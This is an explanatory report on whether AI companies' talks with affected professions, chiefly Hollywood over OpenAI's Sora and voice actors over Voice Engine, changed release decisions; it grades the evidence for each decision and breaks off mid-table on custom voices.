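# Consultations with affected professions before AI releases, and whether they change deployment decisions

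## What counts as consulting a profession before release, and what would show that it mattered?

An affected profession is an occupation whose income, duties or professional standards a new AI product is likely to alter. Pre-release consultation means asking members of that profession for their views on the product before launch, while it can still be changed. AI companies have talked to film studios, actors, news publishers, doctors, teachers and security engineers before particular launches. Some of those talks were consultations in this sense, while in others the company was informing people, hiring labour or negotiating a price. Even a sincere consultation can have no effect on a release, so an account of these talks has to establish what kind of contact took place and, separately, whether it made any difference.

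Industry guidance treats consultation as desirable but not necessary. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a Partnership on AI document that companies, academics and civil society groups developed together, has a baseline tier and a recommended tier above it. For openly released specialised models, consulting "domain experts and affected users" is in the recommended tier, and only "where appropriate".

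### From training to launch

A company first trains a model on a large body of text, images or other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Testing overlaps with this second stage. Staff and outsiders measure what the model can do and try to get round its safeguards, which are the technical or contractual limits on what a product will do or who may use it. The company may then give a small group early access before the launch. It can keep changing the product after launch, for example by tightening a safeguard or withdrawing a feature. The exception is a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. The Partnership on AI points out that the developer of such a model effectively cannot switch off what other people build with it, so the developer needs any advice before release.

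Outsiders can be involved at any of these stages. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would let outside groups run safety assessments on its models during training, and that it was talking to METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had not named a partner or set terms of access. According to OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers spent several months working on snapshots of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from different points in its training. OpenAI also gave a US government team early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and the same team probed it for weaknesses again after release.

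These outsiders came to look for dangers. A company could consult a profession at the same stages, but the timing limits what the profession can change. During training, the company can still leave a body of work out of the training data or teach the model to decline a kind of request. A week before launch, it can realistically change only a default setting or the release date.

### Asking, telling, testing and paying

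Employment law already distinguishes informing people from consulting them. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) defines "information" as the employer giving data to employees' representatives to examine. It defines "consultation" as "the exchange of views and establishment of dialogue", which includes a right to meet the employer and to get a reasoned response to any opinion the representatives give. The directive covers only an employer's own staff, so actors or teachers who do not work for an AI company have no right under it to be consulted by that company.

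English courts have set out in more detail what makes a consultation fair. A public authority with a duty to consult must do so while its proposals are at a "formative stage", give enough reasons for an intelligent response, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the answers into account. In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court declared a council's consultation unlawful. Haringey Council had lost part of its funding for council tax relief and asked residents how to share out the resulting cut in relief. It did not mention that it could instead raise the tax, draw on its reserves or trim services. Only about 20 of 1,287 responses brought up any alternative. The court did not make the council repeat the consultation.

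These duties fall on public authorities, though not every time they ask for views. The Administrative Court Blog's *Seeking views on "sufficiently crystallised" proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025) reports a Court of Appeal ruling that an authority which volunteers to ask for views has not necessarily begun a formal consultation. For a private company that asks a profession for its opinion, the four requirements are only a yardstick. They are still useful, because a company can easily repeat Haringey's mistake by asking actors how a likeness tool should work without asking whether it should exist.

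To distinguish consultation from the other things companies do with professionals, suppose a company has built software that transcribes court hearings, which is the work of court reporters.

| Form of involvement | What it consists of | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release consultation | The company asks for views while something about the product can still change | Four months before launch, it asks the court reporters' association whether the software should issue final transcripts without a human check |
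| Notification | The company tells the profession what it will release, without asking for views that could change it | A week before launch, it emails the association the date and a list of features |
| Early access | Chosen outsiders use the product before the public can | Forty reporters get free accounts a month ahead |
| Red teaming | The company hires people to make the model misbehave | Ten reporters spend a paid week trying to make the software invent testimony |
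| Expert labelling | The company pays professionals to write or grade model answers | Two hundred reporters correct machine transcripts at an hourly rate |
| Licensing talks | The company negotiates a price for material it wants to use | It offers a reporting firm a fee for twenty years of recordings |

In practice, testing and consultation can be hard to tell apart. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, OpenAI defined red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities and outputs, and included work by its own staff and automated attackers as well as by outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a milder exercise, which it calls subject-matter expert probing. A panel of specialists tried their own biology scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and scored how far the model would help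 a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI used the scores in its overall assessment for deployment. Such probing provides expert evidence about what a model can do, but it becomes consultation only if the company also asks the experts what it should do about the release.

Early access raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use upcoming models, as a complement to red teaming and third-party tests. An account alone only lets its holder see the product. If the company also sends the forty court reporters a questionnaire about default settings it has not yet decided, it is consulting them as well as giving them early access.

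Labelling may alter the model more than any meeting does. A court reporter who corrects ten thousand lines of transcript changes what the software writes, but has no say in whether courts will get it. The Partnership on AI's guidance accordingly treats annotation as a labour issue, and covers a living wage, clear instructions and a way to report problems. Licensing talks give the other side some power, since a firm that refuses to sell keeps its recordings out of the product. But this is only a seller's power, and it depends on how much the AI company needs the recordings.

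### What there is to decide

A deployment decision covers whether and when to release a product, to whom, and with which default settings and safeguards. Advice could change any of these.

Companies sometimes withhold a model entirely, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A refusal to release can be hard to distinguish from a delay. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described a choice not to release the model, while the Associated Press called the same decision a delay.

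Who gets access to a model is a finer measure of a deployment decision than whether the model was released. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own service, available to other software through a controlled connection, downloadable, and fully open. Google chose a point near the closed end in September 2026, when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators make such choices, and observes that under existing schemes developers make them for their own interfaces. People outside the company can take part in the decision only if the company lets them.

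Defaults determine what happens to people who do nothing. An opt-out default lets a company use a person's work or likeness until that person objects, whereas an opt-in default requires the person's agreement first. Switching from opt-out to opt-in moves the burden of acting from the person to the company, even if the software stays the same.

A release's safeguards, audience and date tend to change together, as they did in Anthropic's 2026 releases. The company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a new class of model and had let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it released a public version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that in the public version, Fable 5, a weaker model answers questions on some sensitive topics. Anthropic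 set the trigger for this switch conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and accepted that some harmless requests would be caught. The switch happens in under 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model with some of those limits lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. So a profession that asks for a later date may get a stricter filter instead, and whether its advice worked depends on which of these it cared about.

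### Testing for influence

Political scientists face the same problem when they study lobbyists' influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats influence as a causal link between what a group wants and the decision that follows. For a product release, this raises four questions: what the company planned before it consulted anyone, what the profession advised, what the company then did, and what it would have done without the advice.

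Researchers can answer the first three questions from documents. The fourth is counterfactual, and the only way to answer it is to list whatever else might have pushed the company in the same direction (a lawsuit, a regulator, a failed internal test, a rival's launch) and check whether any of it would have been enough to produce the same decision. Dür calls this process-tracing, which means following a decision step by step from cause to effect.

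A match between what a profession wanted and what it got does not show that consulting it changed the decision. If a profession had petitioned OpenAI in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have got its wish, but Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, traced the delay to worries voiced by the company's own researchers. Accounts from the people involved can also be biased. Dür warns that lobbyists may exaggerate their impact to please their members, while officials insist that nobody swayed them. A company launching a product probably has the opposite bias to those officials, since it has good reason to credit its advisers.

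The number of meetings held also doesn't show whether a consultation mattered. The scoring scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has separate items for whether a team has a process for engaging the people concerned and whether their input entered the final decisions, and a company could do well on the first but fail the second.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of an evaluation programme for an AI agent, illustrates how hard the fourth question can be to answer, even with good records. The reviewer's average impression of the pre-release version fell from 8.50 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.92 at the end of June. Engineers reversed the change at fault, scores recovered, and the problem never reached users. But the log of changes contains no reference to an evaluation finding, and nobody recorded whether the reviewer's scores or the engineers' own tests prompted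 the reversal.

### Four grades of evidence

The answers vary in completeness, so it helps to grade them. In the court transcript example, the association advises that a certified reporter sign every transcript, and the software launches with that signature required by default. What an outsider can conclude from this depends on what else is on record.

- **Documented change.** Records show the earlier plan, the advice and the altered plan, and the advice is the best explanation of the alteration. Here, a plan from January has the software issuing final transcripts unsigned, minutes from February contain the association's objection, and a revised plan from March cites it. No judge, insurer or customer had asked for the same thing.
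- **Claimed change.** The company says that advice altered the product, but no record of the earlier plan is public. Its launch post reads "reporters asked for a signature, and we listened". That may be perfectly true. The signature may also have been in the plan from the start.
- **Change with rival causes.** The decision moved the way the advisers wanted, but other known pressures could explain it. The January plan and the objection are both public, and so is an announcement from the state's judges, two weeks before the revision, that they would reject unsigned transcripts.
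- **No change found.** No public trace shows that the advice altered anything. For this grade the ending has to be different: the software launches in May as planned, and the transcripts go out unsigned.

Each grade applies to a single decision, so a company that accepts the signature but rejects a request to delay the launch has two entries. The grades measure the quality of the evidence, not the size of the change. Dür describes a case study in which an oil companies' forum fended off a European compensation fund for oil pollution, but the researcher still judged the forum not particularly influential because the effect touched only technical questions. Yet a technical choice such as a default setting can decide who gets paid.

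Records good enough for the top grade exist in AI, at least for technical reviewers. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that others might do with them. It asked outside assessors to criticise the method over several weeks. According to OpenAI, the published documents list the recommendations it adopted and explain why it rejected the others. The changes were to the test procedure and the assessors were not from an affected profession, but a company could keep the same kind of list after meeting with teachers.

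### What stays out of sight

The public mostly learns of a consultation because the company announced it or someone leaked it. Neither route gives a fair sample, because companies tend to announce the talks that went well and leaks tend to come from quarrels. Dür found the same bias toward conflict in research on lobbying, where case studies focus on the most contentious decisions because those draw the most attention.

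Contracts further limit what outsiders can see. The agreements that OpenAI has published in excerpt require outside testers to get written approval before publishing their research, and they make the agreement's own terms confidential. METR (2026) began its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that it had the final say on what goes into its system cards, the safety reports it issues with a model, though it shows evaluators its summaries of their work first.

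In the autumn of 2026, the terms on which outside evaluators could publish were in dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were nevertheless seeking significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, and that it kept a right to sign off reports only with new firms. OpenAI replied that it removed secret details but did not want to approve whole reports. These evaluators are specialist firms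 with lawyers and a negotiated right to publish, so a doctor or an illustrator who gives an afternoon's advice under a non-disclosure agreement presumably has less freedom to describe it.

Secrecy alone does not prove bad faith, since the European Union directive requires employees' representatives to keep information confidential where the employer has a legitimate interest in secrecy. But secrecy does mean that outsiders seldom see the January plan, and no case can reach the top grade without it.

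Some advice leaves no trace, even in an open archive. If the court reporters' association had reviewed and approved a plan that already required signatures, the plan would have stayed the same. The record would look as if the company had ignored the association, even though it might have dropped the requirement if the reporters had been indifferent. A company may also make concessions before anyone asks. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where officials drafting a reform are likely to anticipate the farm lobby's reaction, so the lobby hardly needs to act. A studio or union known for suing could similarly influence a product plan months before the first meeting.

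A finding of "no change" describes only the public record, so it will miss some influence. Publicity creates the opposite error, because companies publicize the cases they are proud of. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, so the share of known consultations that changed a release is a poor estimate of how often consultation works.

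## Did talks with Hollywood change how OpenAI released Sora?

Sora was OpenAI's video generator, which turned a written description into a short clip. In 2024, months before a release, OpenAI executives visited studios and talent agencies and asked for advice. In September 2025, about a week before launching a new version, they told many of the same firms how it would use their characters. Most of the safeguards Hollywood wanted came after that launch, once the complaints were public and lawsuits looked likely.

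The dispute involved studios' copyright in characters such as SpongeBob SquarePants and actors' claims over their likeness, meaning their face and voice. OpenAI had a separate rule for each by the time it launched Sora, but the company and the agencies gave different accounts of its earlier plans.

### Asking for advice in 2024

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024. Within weeks it had met talent agencies and was preparing to meet studios and media executives, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI to Meet With Hollywood Studios and Talent Agencies on Sora Integration*. Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, led the introductory talks, which were partly a sales pitch because OpenAI wanted filmmakers to use the tool. A company representative, quoted in No Film School's *OpenAI Is Meeting With Hollywood Studios and Filmmakers*, described "a deliberate strategy of working in collaboration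 with industry".

Brookings' *How OpenAI's Sora hurts the creative industries* reports that, according to people who attended, Lightcap and Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sought film leaders' advice on how to approach Sora's public release later that year. OpenAI could still change its plans, so this was pre-release consultation, though with a narrow group. The reported meetings were with studios, agencies and media executives, while Brookings includes writers, designers and artists among the people whose tasks Sora could displace. Many observers thought OpenAI was trying to appease the production side of the industry, soon after a 118-day strike by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

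None of these accounts includes the film leaders' advice, so outsiders cannot check whether the release reflected it. OpenAI released Sora in December 2024, a few weeks after some of its artist testers publicly protested about how the company was using them.

The talks did not bring in many customers. In February 2025 OpenAI executives went back to Los Angeles hoping for deals with the major studios, but the studios turned them down. Citing a Bloomberg report, Steinberg (2025) writes in *OpenAI can't afford to ignore Hollywood's warning* that the studios refused because they worried about what OpenAI would do with their data and feared a backlash from unions. According to Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*, uptake was also slow because the technology was not yet good enough to be useful.

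### A week's notice

Sora 2 could generate dialogue and sound effects, and it came with a TikTok-like app in which people scrolled through one another's clips. Users could also record themselves and then appear in generated videos, a feature OpenAI called cameos.

OpenAI began telling agencies and studios about the new version roughly a week before the launch, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's New Video Generator Would Require Copyright Owners to Opt Out*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Copyrighted characters would appear in users' videos unless their owners opted out. Newcomer reports that, unlike the year before, OpenAI held hardly any meetings and informed the studios tersely. It was anxious to avoid a leak, and had barely given most of its own employees access to the app.

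The opt-out was laborious to use. Barkin explains in *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* that copyright owners could not request blanket protection and had to ask OpenAI to block specific characters or flag particular videos. A large studio would have had only a few days before launch to go through its catalogue character by character. Barkin also notes that OpenAI had notified large agencies and studios, which may have left smaller creators uninformed.

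Accounts conflict over what OpenAI told the agencies about actors. Cho (2025) reports in *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood* that one major agency heard about the changes secondhand and had to contact OpenAI itself. An executive at the agency called OpenAI "purposely misleading" because its staff had kept promoting an opt-in system that would protect the agency's clients. When agencies compared notes, they found that OpenAI had told some of them that opt-in would cover both likenesses and characters, and had told others the opposite. In *Hollywood-AI battle heats up*, Lee and Masunaga cite two unnamed people who said that actors would be included unless they opted out. OpenAI disputes that, saying it always intended to give actors and other public figures control over their likeness.

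One agency may have won a change before the launch. WME, whose clients include Michael B. Jordan and Oprah Winfrey, first heard that its clients would have to opt out individually, according to The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*. OpenAI later told WME that it would not use its clients' likenesses without permission. The opt-out requirement had appalled the agents, and Tangermann's *It Sounds Like OpenAI Really, Really Messed Up With Hollywood* quotes a WME partner who thought a client would very likely fire an agent over it.

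The date of OpenAI's second message to WME is unclear. By 29 September, the day before the launch, OpenAI was saying that Sora would not generate recognisable public figures unless they had opted in. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company treated likeness and copyright "distinctly", according to Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI’s Sora promises ‘unprecedented realism’ in AI-generated videos*. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published on launch day, promised to require consent for cameos and take measures to block depictions of other public figures. These statements are consistent both with opt-in for actors having been the plan all along and with OpenAI having retreated a few days earlier after a row with WME. The agents who described a retreat were mostly anonymous and some were considering litigation, while OpenAI had an obvious reason to deny that it had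 ever meant to use actors without asking them.

OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law that the company had consulted rights holders both before and after the release as part of a "thoughtful, deliberative process" (*OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*, 2025). He gave no example of advice that the company had taken. He may have been counting the 2024 meetings, or conversations that never became public. But OpenAI launched with the same rule for copyrighted characters that it had described in its September notices, so it appears to have notified the studios that month rather than consulted them.

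### The reversal after three days

Sora 2 launched by invitation only on 30 September, and clips of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Rick and Morty soon filled the app. OpenAI's head of media partnerships, Varun Shetty, defended the opt-out rule in an interview with Newcomer. He said it gave users freedom of expression and that OpenAI had to keep up with other companies doing the same. Newcomer published his remarks on 3 October, and a few hours later Altman announced a change of policy.

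In his post, which Cartoon Brew reproduced in full, Altman promised rights holders finer control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". He also promised that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who allowed their characters to appear. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the question at length before the release, but that having a product in use let it "do more than just theorize".

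By then WME had withdrawn all its clients, other agencies and studios were warning theirs to opt out, and lawyers were predicting copyright suits. Several of the best-known protests came too late to have caused the announcement. The Motion Picture Association, the major studios' trade group, issued its statement on Monday 6 October. No Film School's *Hollywood Fights Back Against Sora 2* reports that its chairman, Charles Rivkin, acknowledged Altman's promise and insisted that preventing infringement "remains their responsibility", meaning OpenAI's rather than the studios'. Later that week, Creative Artists Agency (CAA) said the people it represents have a fundamental right to control, permission and compensation, according to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*. SAG-AFTRA's leaders said the opt-out model threatened the industry's economic foundation. These statements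 may have pushed OpenAI to keep its promise.

At a developers' event on the same Monday, Altman said that the change came from talking to stakeholders, and that people had reacted differently to the real product than to the idea of it. *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* (Field, 2025) also reports his argument that people ignore OpenAI's technology until it is released, so release is the only way he knows to help society adjust.

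If Altman is right, consulting people before a release has limited value, because nobody can give good advice about a product they have not used. Users' response to cameos gives this view some support. Altman said he had expected users to make their cameos either public or private, but many wanted to allow them with conditions. A meeting in August might well have missed this preference. OpenAI responded within days by letting users write instructions, such as a ban on political commentary.

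The argument works less well for copyright. OpenAI could have shown the app to a few studios and agencies, but it was worried about leaks. Even without seeing a clip, the agencies had objected from a description that OpenAI should ask before using someone's property. Cho describes those talks as contentious from the first round. Speaking about Sora's harms more generally, an advocate at the consumer group Public Citizen told Fortune (2025) that much of what happened "seems foreseeable".

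Legal risk alone might have led OpenAI to reverse course after three days, even without Hollywood's advice. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued the AI firms Midjourney and MiniMax for copyright infringement, and OpenAI was defending several copyright suits of its own. Its strongest defence would have been fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Barkin thought this defence would be hard to win where generated videos closely resembled the originals, especially since a 2023 Supreme Court decision had narrowed what counts as a transformative use.

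Some critics suspected that OpenAI had planned the whole sequence. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, accused it of orchestrating the launch to maximise media coverage, and an agency executive called the opt-out "a very calculated set of moves". The app did reach the top of the App Store while the characters were freely available. If OpenAI always meant to tighten the rule once it had an audience, neither the talks nor the protests caused the change. Chang denied this to Bloomberg Law, saying he "would not have done it this way" as a press stunt. No internal document has settled the matter, but the explanation that OpenAI took a legal risk and then backed down needs fewer assumptions.

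OpenAI was also slow to turn the promise into a working opt-in. Later in October, agency sources told The Hollywood Reporter that studios still had to flag each property they wanted to keep out, using a link that worked more like a form for reporting infringements. According to The A.V. Club, the sources also said that OpenAI had nobody dedicated to copyright safeguards at launch, though it had since added a few people. OpenAI said it had filters against well-known characters and a team of reviewers removing material. Users found ways around the filters. In early November, the company was still answering complaints from a Japanese trade association whose members include Studio Ghibli and the game maker Square Enix.

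### Bryan Cranston's complaint

At launch, Sora's rules required people to opt in before their likeness could be used, but this did not always work. Users generated the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not opted in. One widely seen clip showed him in a selfie with a synthetic Michael Jackson. Cranston told his union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October it published a joint statement with him, OpenAI, CAA, United Talent Agency (UTA) and the Association of Talent Agents (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

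In the statement, OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards against copying the voice or likeness of people who had not opted in. It also committed to answering complaints quickly. All the signatories endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a pending federal bill that would protect people against unauthorised digital replicas. Cranston thanked OpenAI for improving its safeguards. The union's president, Sean Astin, called the outcome positive but said the opt-in policy "must be durable".

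The clearest sequence in the Sora case began when a performer reported a specific fault. His union and agents took it up, and OpenAI said it had fixed it. The policy stayed the same, but OpenAI enforced it better. The union could have looked for this kind of failure before launch if OpenAI had given it early access, since its members' names are the obvious ones to try.

The signatories also agreed that opt-in for voice and likeness had been OpenAI's policy "from the start". This supports the company's account of what happened in September, and the signatories included two agencies whose staff had complained to The Hollywood Reporter. WME, which had reported hearing the opposite, did not sign. The statement was negotiated, so it is weak evidence of what anyone said by phone a month earlier.

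OpenAI was under pressure over other people's likenesses at the same time. It paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and said that the estates of historical figures could ask it to block such videos, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*. The University of Miami law review article *Forgiveness Before Permission* objects that this approach leaves families to search the internet for misuse and then ask for its removal. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had made a similar point about copyright to NPR, saying that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025).

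### The Disney agreement and the end of Sora

In December 2025 Disney, one of the companies OpenAI had courted in 2024, agreed to license its characters for Sora. The three-year agreement was to let users make videos with characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

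In these licensing talks, Disney had something to sell. Lawyers had suggested in October that Hollywood's protests might be a way to force OpenAI to pay for content, and the agreement is consistent with that. It would have given one large owner a contract, which is a firmer opt-in than a promise in a blog post. An actor or a small animation studio had much less to bargain with.

The contract did not give Disney control over Sora's future. In late March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, which ended the Disney agreement before any money had changed hands. The app was no longer available by 26 April.

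OpenAI seems to have closed Sora mainly for commercial reasons. The app used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned, and OpenAI wanted that capacity for robotics and software agents. The Ankler's *How Sora Played Hollywood On Its Way to Dying* puts the cost at $15 million a day and describes a steep fall in downloads and spending from the end of 2025. It also says Hollywood's resistance "helped to choke its growth". That is plausible, since Sora had become popular by letting people use famous characters and would lose some of its appeal without them. But given the expense and falling demand, OpenAI would probably have closed it whatever the agencies thought.

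### Grading the decisions

The case contains several decisions, and they do not all get the same grade.

| Decision | Before or after launch | Pressure that preceded it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release of Sora, December 2024 | Before | Advice from film executives, content unknown | No change found |
| Opt-out for characters in Sora 2 | Before | Agencies' objections in the final week | No change found |
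| Opt-in for likeness in Sora 2 | Before | WME's complaint, by the agencies' account | No change found, but disputed |
| Promise of control closer to opt-in for characters, 3 October 2025 | Three days after | Withdrawals by agencies, bad press, likely lawsuits | Change with rival causes |
| Stronger blocks on voice and likeness, by 20 October 2025 | Up to three weeks after | Cranston's complaint, pressure from his union and agents, a pending bill | Change with rival causes |
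| Closure, March 2026 | Six months after | High costs, falling use, Hollywood's resistance | Change with rival causes |

The likeness rule is hard to classify under the scheme because the advisers say they changed the plan, while the company says there was nothing to change. A dated email from OpenAI to WME setting out an opt-out for actors would raise its classification, possibly to a documented change. The rule would then be the only safeguard in this case known to have been changed by Hollywood before the public had the product.

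The 3 October promise currently comes closest to the top grade. The old rule, the objections and the new rule are all public, and it falls short only because of the number of other possible explanations. But even a documented change here would be evidence that protest after a release can work, and would provide little evidence about consultation before one.

A company that held no such talks would be a useful comparison, and ByteDance, the Chinese firm that created TikTok, may be one. Its video generator, Seedance, caused what The Ankler calls a "meltdown" in the entertainment industry. If ByteDance consulted nobody and still restricted Seedance after the studios complained, then complaints alone can lead to this kind of concession, and there is less reason to think OpenAI's earlier meetings contributed to its concessions.

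### What the Kennedy group asks for

Contact between the two industries continued after Sora ended. In an April 2026 interview with Variety, quoted by Reality Tea, Altman said creative people often told him they wanted to "give input into the next model". By July, Hollywood was forming partnerships with AI start-ups more and more openly, according to The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026).

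Kathleen Kennedy, the film producer, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, had also been bringing filmmakers, studio executives and technologists together for private talks since November 2023, three months before OpenAI first showed Sora. The group published its first framework in August 2026, after an event with 120 participants. Rushfield (2026) printed the framework in *First Look* and described the meetings, which he had attended on condition that they stayed off the record. A Google vice president took part. Because the talks were private, outsiders cannot tell whether any participant influenced an AI company's product plans.

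The framework gives names to three kinds of AI use in finished footage. The first covers routine tools such as noise reduction and wire removal, many of which have been in editing software for years. In the second, "Human Generative Workflows", artists use generative models under close control, often after training a small model on their own drawings. The third, "Machine Generative", covers material that a model produces from a prompt and that substitutes for human creative work. The group's example of the second category is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film by a team of about forty-five that included Google DeepMind researchers. The animators supplied rough animation for the models to follow, painted over results they disliked, and retrained the models. Most Sora clips would presumably belong in the third category.

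The group asks very little of AI companies directly. It leaves training data, licensing, consent, the effect on jobs and economic policy for separate discussion, and these include most of what Hollywood and OpenAI had fought about. Its proposed next steps are mainly for the film industry: publishing the vocabulary, working with existing labelling schemes, and perhaps setting up a modest standing body with members from different sides. The proposal most relevant to AI companies is to begin negotiating consent for machine-generated performances by actors, where the group thinks agreement is closest.

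The group also makes an indirect demand through copyright. It labels machine-generated footage as not copyrightable, or probably not, and artist-controlled work as copyrightable. A studio that cannot own its footage has little reason to pay for the tool that made it, so AI companies that want studios as customers would have to build tools that give artists detailed control. The group's distinction is firmer than the US Copyright Office guidance that the framework quotes. Under that guidance, prompts alone do not give a user sufficient control with current technology, but whether a person has contributed enough to count as an author has to be decided case by case.

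## Did talks with media partners change OpenAI's voice cloning and news search?

In 2024 OpenAI asked for outside advice on two products that affect people who speak or write for a living. One was Voice Engine, a model that copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The other was a ChatGPT search feature that answers questions from news articles and other web pages. OpenAI held Voice Engine back from general release and has not published the advice it received on the model. It credited news publishers with improvements to search, but only in general terms, and outsiders cannot see how the feature worked before the publishers commented.

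### Copying a voice from fifteen seconds

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and explained the technique in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a text. To imitate someone, it needs only a 15-second sample of their speech and a text to read. It produces the audio by diffusion, starting with random noise and removing it in steps until the result sounds like that person reading the text.

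OpenAI's voice cloning model needs no extra training for each new speaker, so anyone with access to it could copy a voice from a voicemail or an interview. So many recordings of actors and newsreaders are already public that they cannot protect themselves by keeping recordings private. They depend on limits on who may use the model and on someone checking that the speaker agreed to the copying.

OpenAI was using the model in its own products well before it asked for views on voice cloning. In May 2023 it began choosing voices for ChatGPT's spoken mode, with help from voice actors, talent agencies, casting directors and industry advisers. That November it gave developers six preset voices, each based on a voice actor's 15-second sample. By OpenAI's account, these contacts were mostly about casting. OpenAI has not reported any conversation with agents in 2023 about what actors thought of voice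 cloning, though an agent negotiating for a client may well have raised it.

### Five testers and some unnamed advisers

In late 2023 OpenAI began privately testing voice cloning with a small group of partners. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published the following March, named five of them. Age of Learning, an education company, made voice-overs and spoken replies to pupils. HeyGen, which makes video avatars, translated videos while keeping the original speaker's voice. Dimagi used the model to give community health workers feedback in languages including Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox offered more natural voices to people who cannot speak. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute used audio from a school project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

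These five had early access because each had a use for the product. They could tell OpenAI where a voice sounded wrong or a rule got in the way, but they had little reason to argue against a release. None was a news organisation, an actors' union or a talent agency. Two were using the model for voice-overs and translated video, work that voice actors are paid to do.

The testers agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right, and to require explicit and informed consent from the original speaker. They also agreed to tell audiences that the voices were AI-generated, and not to build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio to make it traceable and monitored how the testers used the model.

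OpenAI described its wider consultation in one sentence, saying it was engaging with partners from "government, media, entertainment, education, civil society and beyond" to make sure it incorporated their feedback. It did not name the partners or give any example of their advice.

OpenAI said the conversations and small tests would help it decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale". By that description it was consulting before release, since the advice could still have led it not to launch. But it already believed that any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

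By June OpenAI was describing the preview's purpose differently, writing that it had aimed to raise awareness of synthetic voices and to support four changes in the wider world, such as banks no longer accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. It also said the small tests were still informing its safeguards. But a preview meant to get other people to adapt can succeed regardless of what they think of the product.

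### Custom voices for selected customers

OpenAI also announced in June 2024 that it would restrict the spoken output of GPT-4o to preset voices. By October 2026 it was offering voice copying to some customers. Its developer documentation describes "custom voices", which a customer can create from a recording of up to 60 seconds. The documentation does not mention Voice Engine, so the service may run on a later model.

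| Issue | OpenAI's position in March 2024 | Custom voices in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy a voice | A small group of testers | "Eligible customers", who must contact the sales team |
| Consent | Testers had to obtain the speaker's explicit and informed consent | The speaker records a set sentence of consent |
| Check on the speaker | Recommended for any broad release | The voice in the sample must match the voice in the consent recording |
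| List of protected voices | Recommended for any broad release | Not mentioned |

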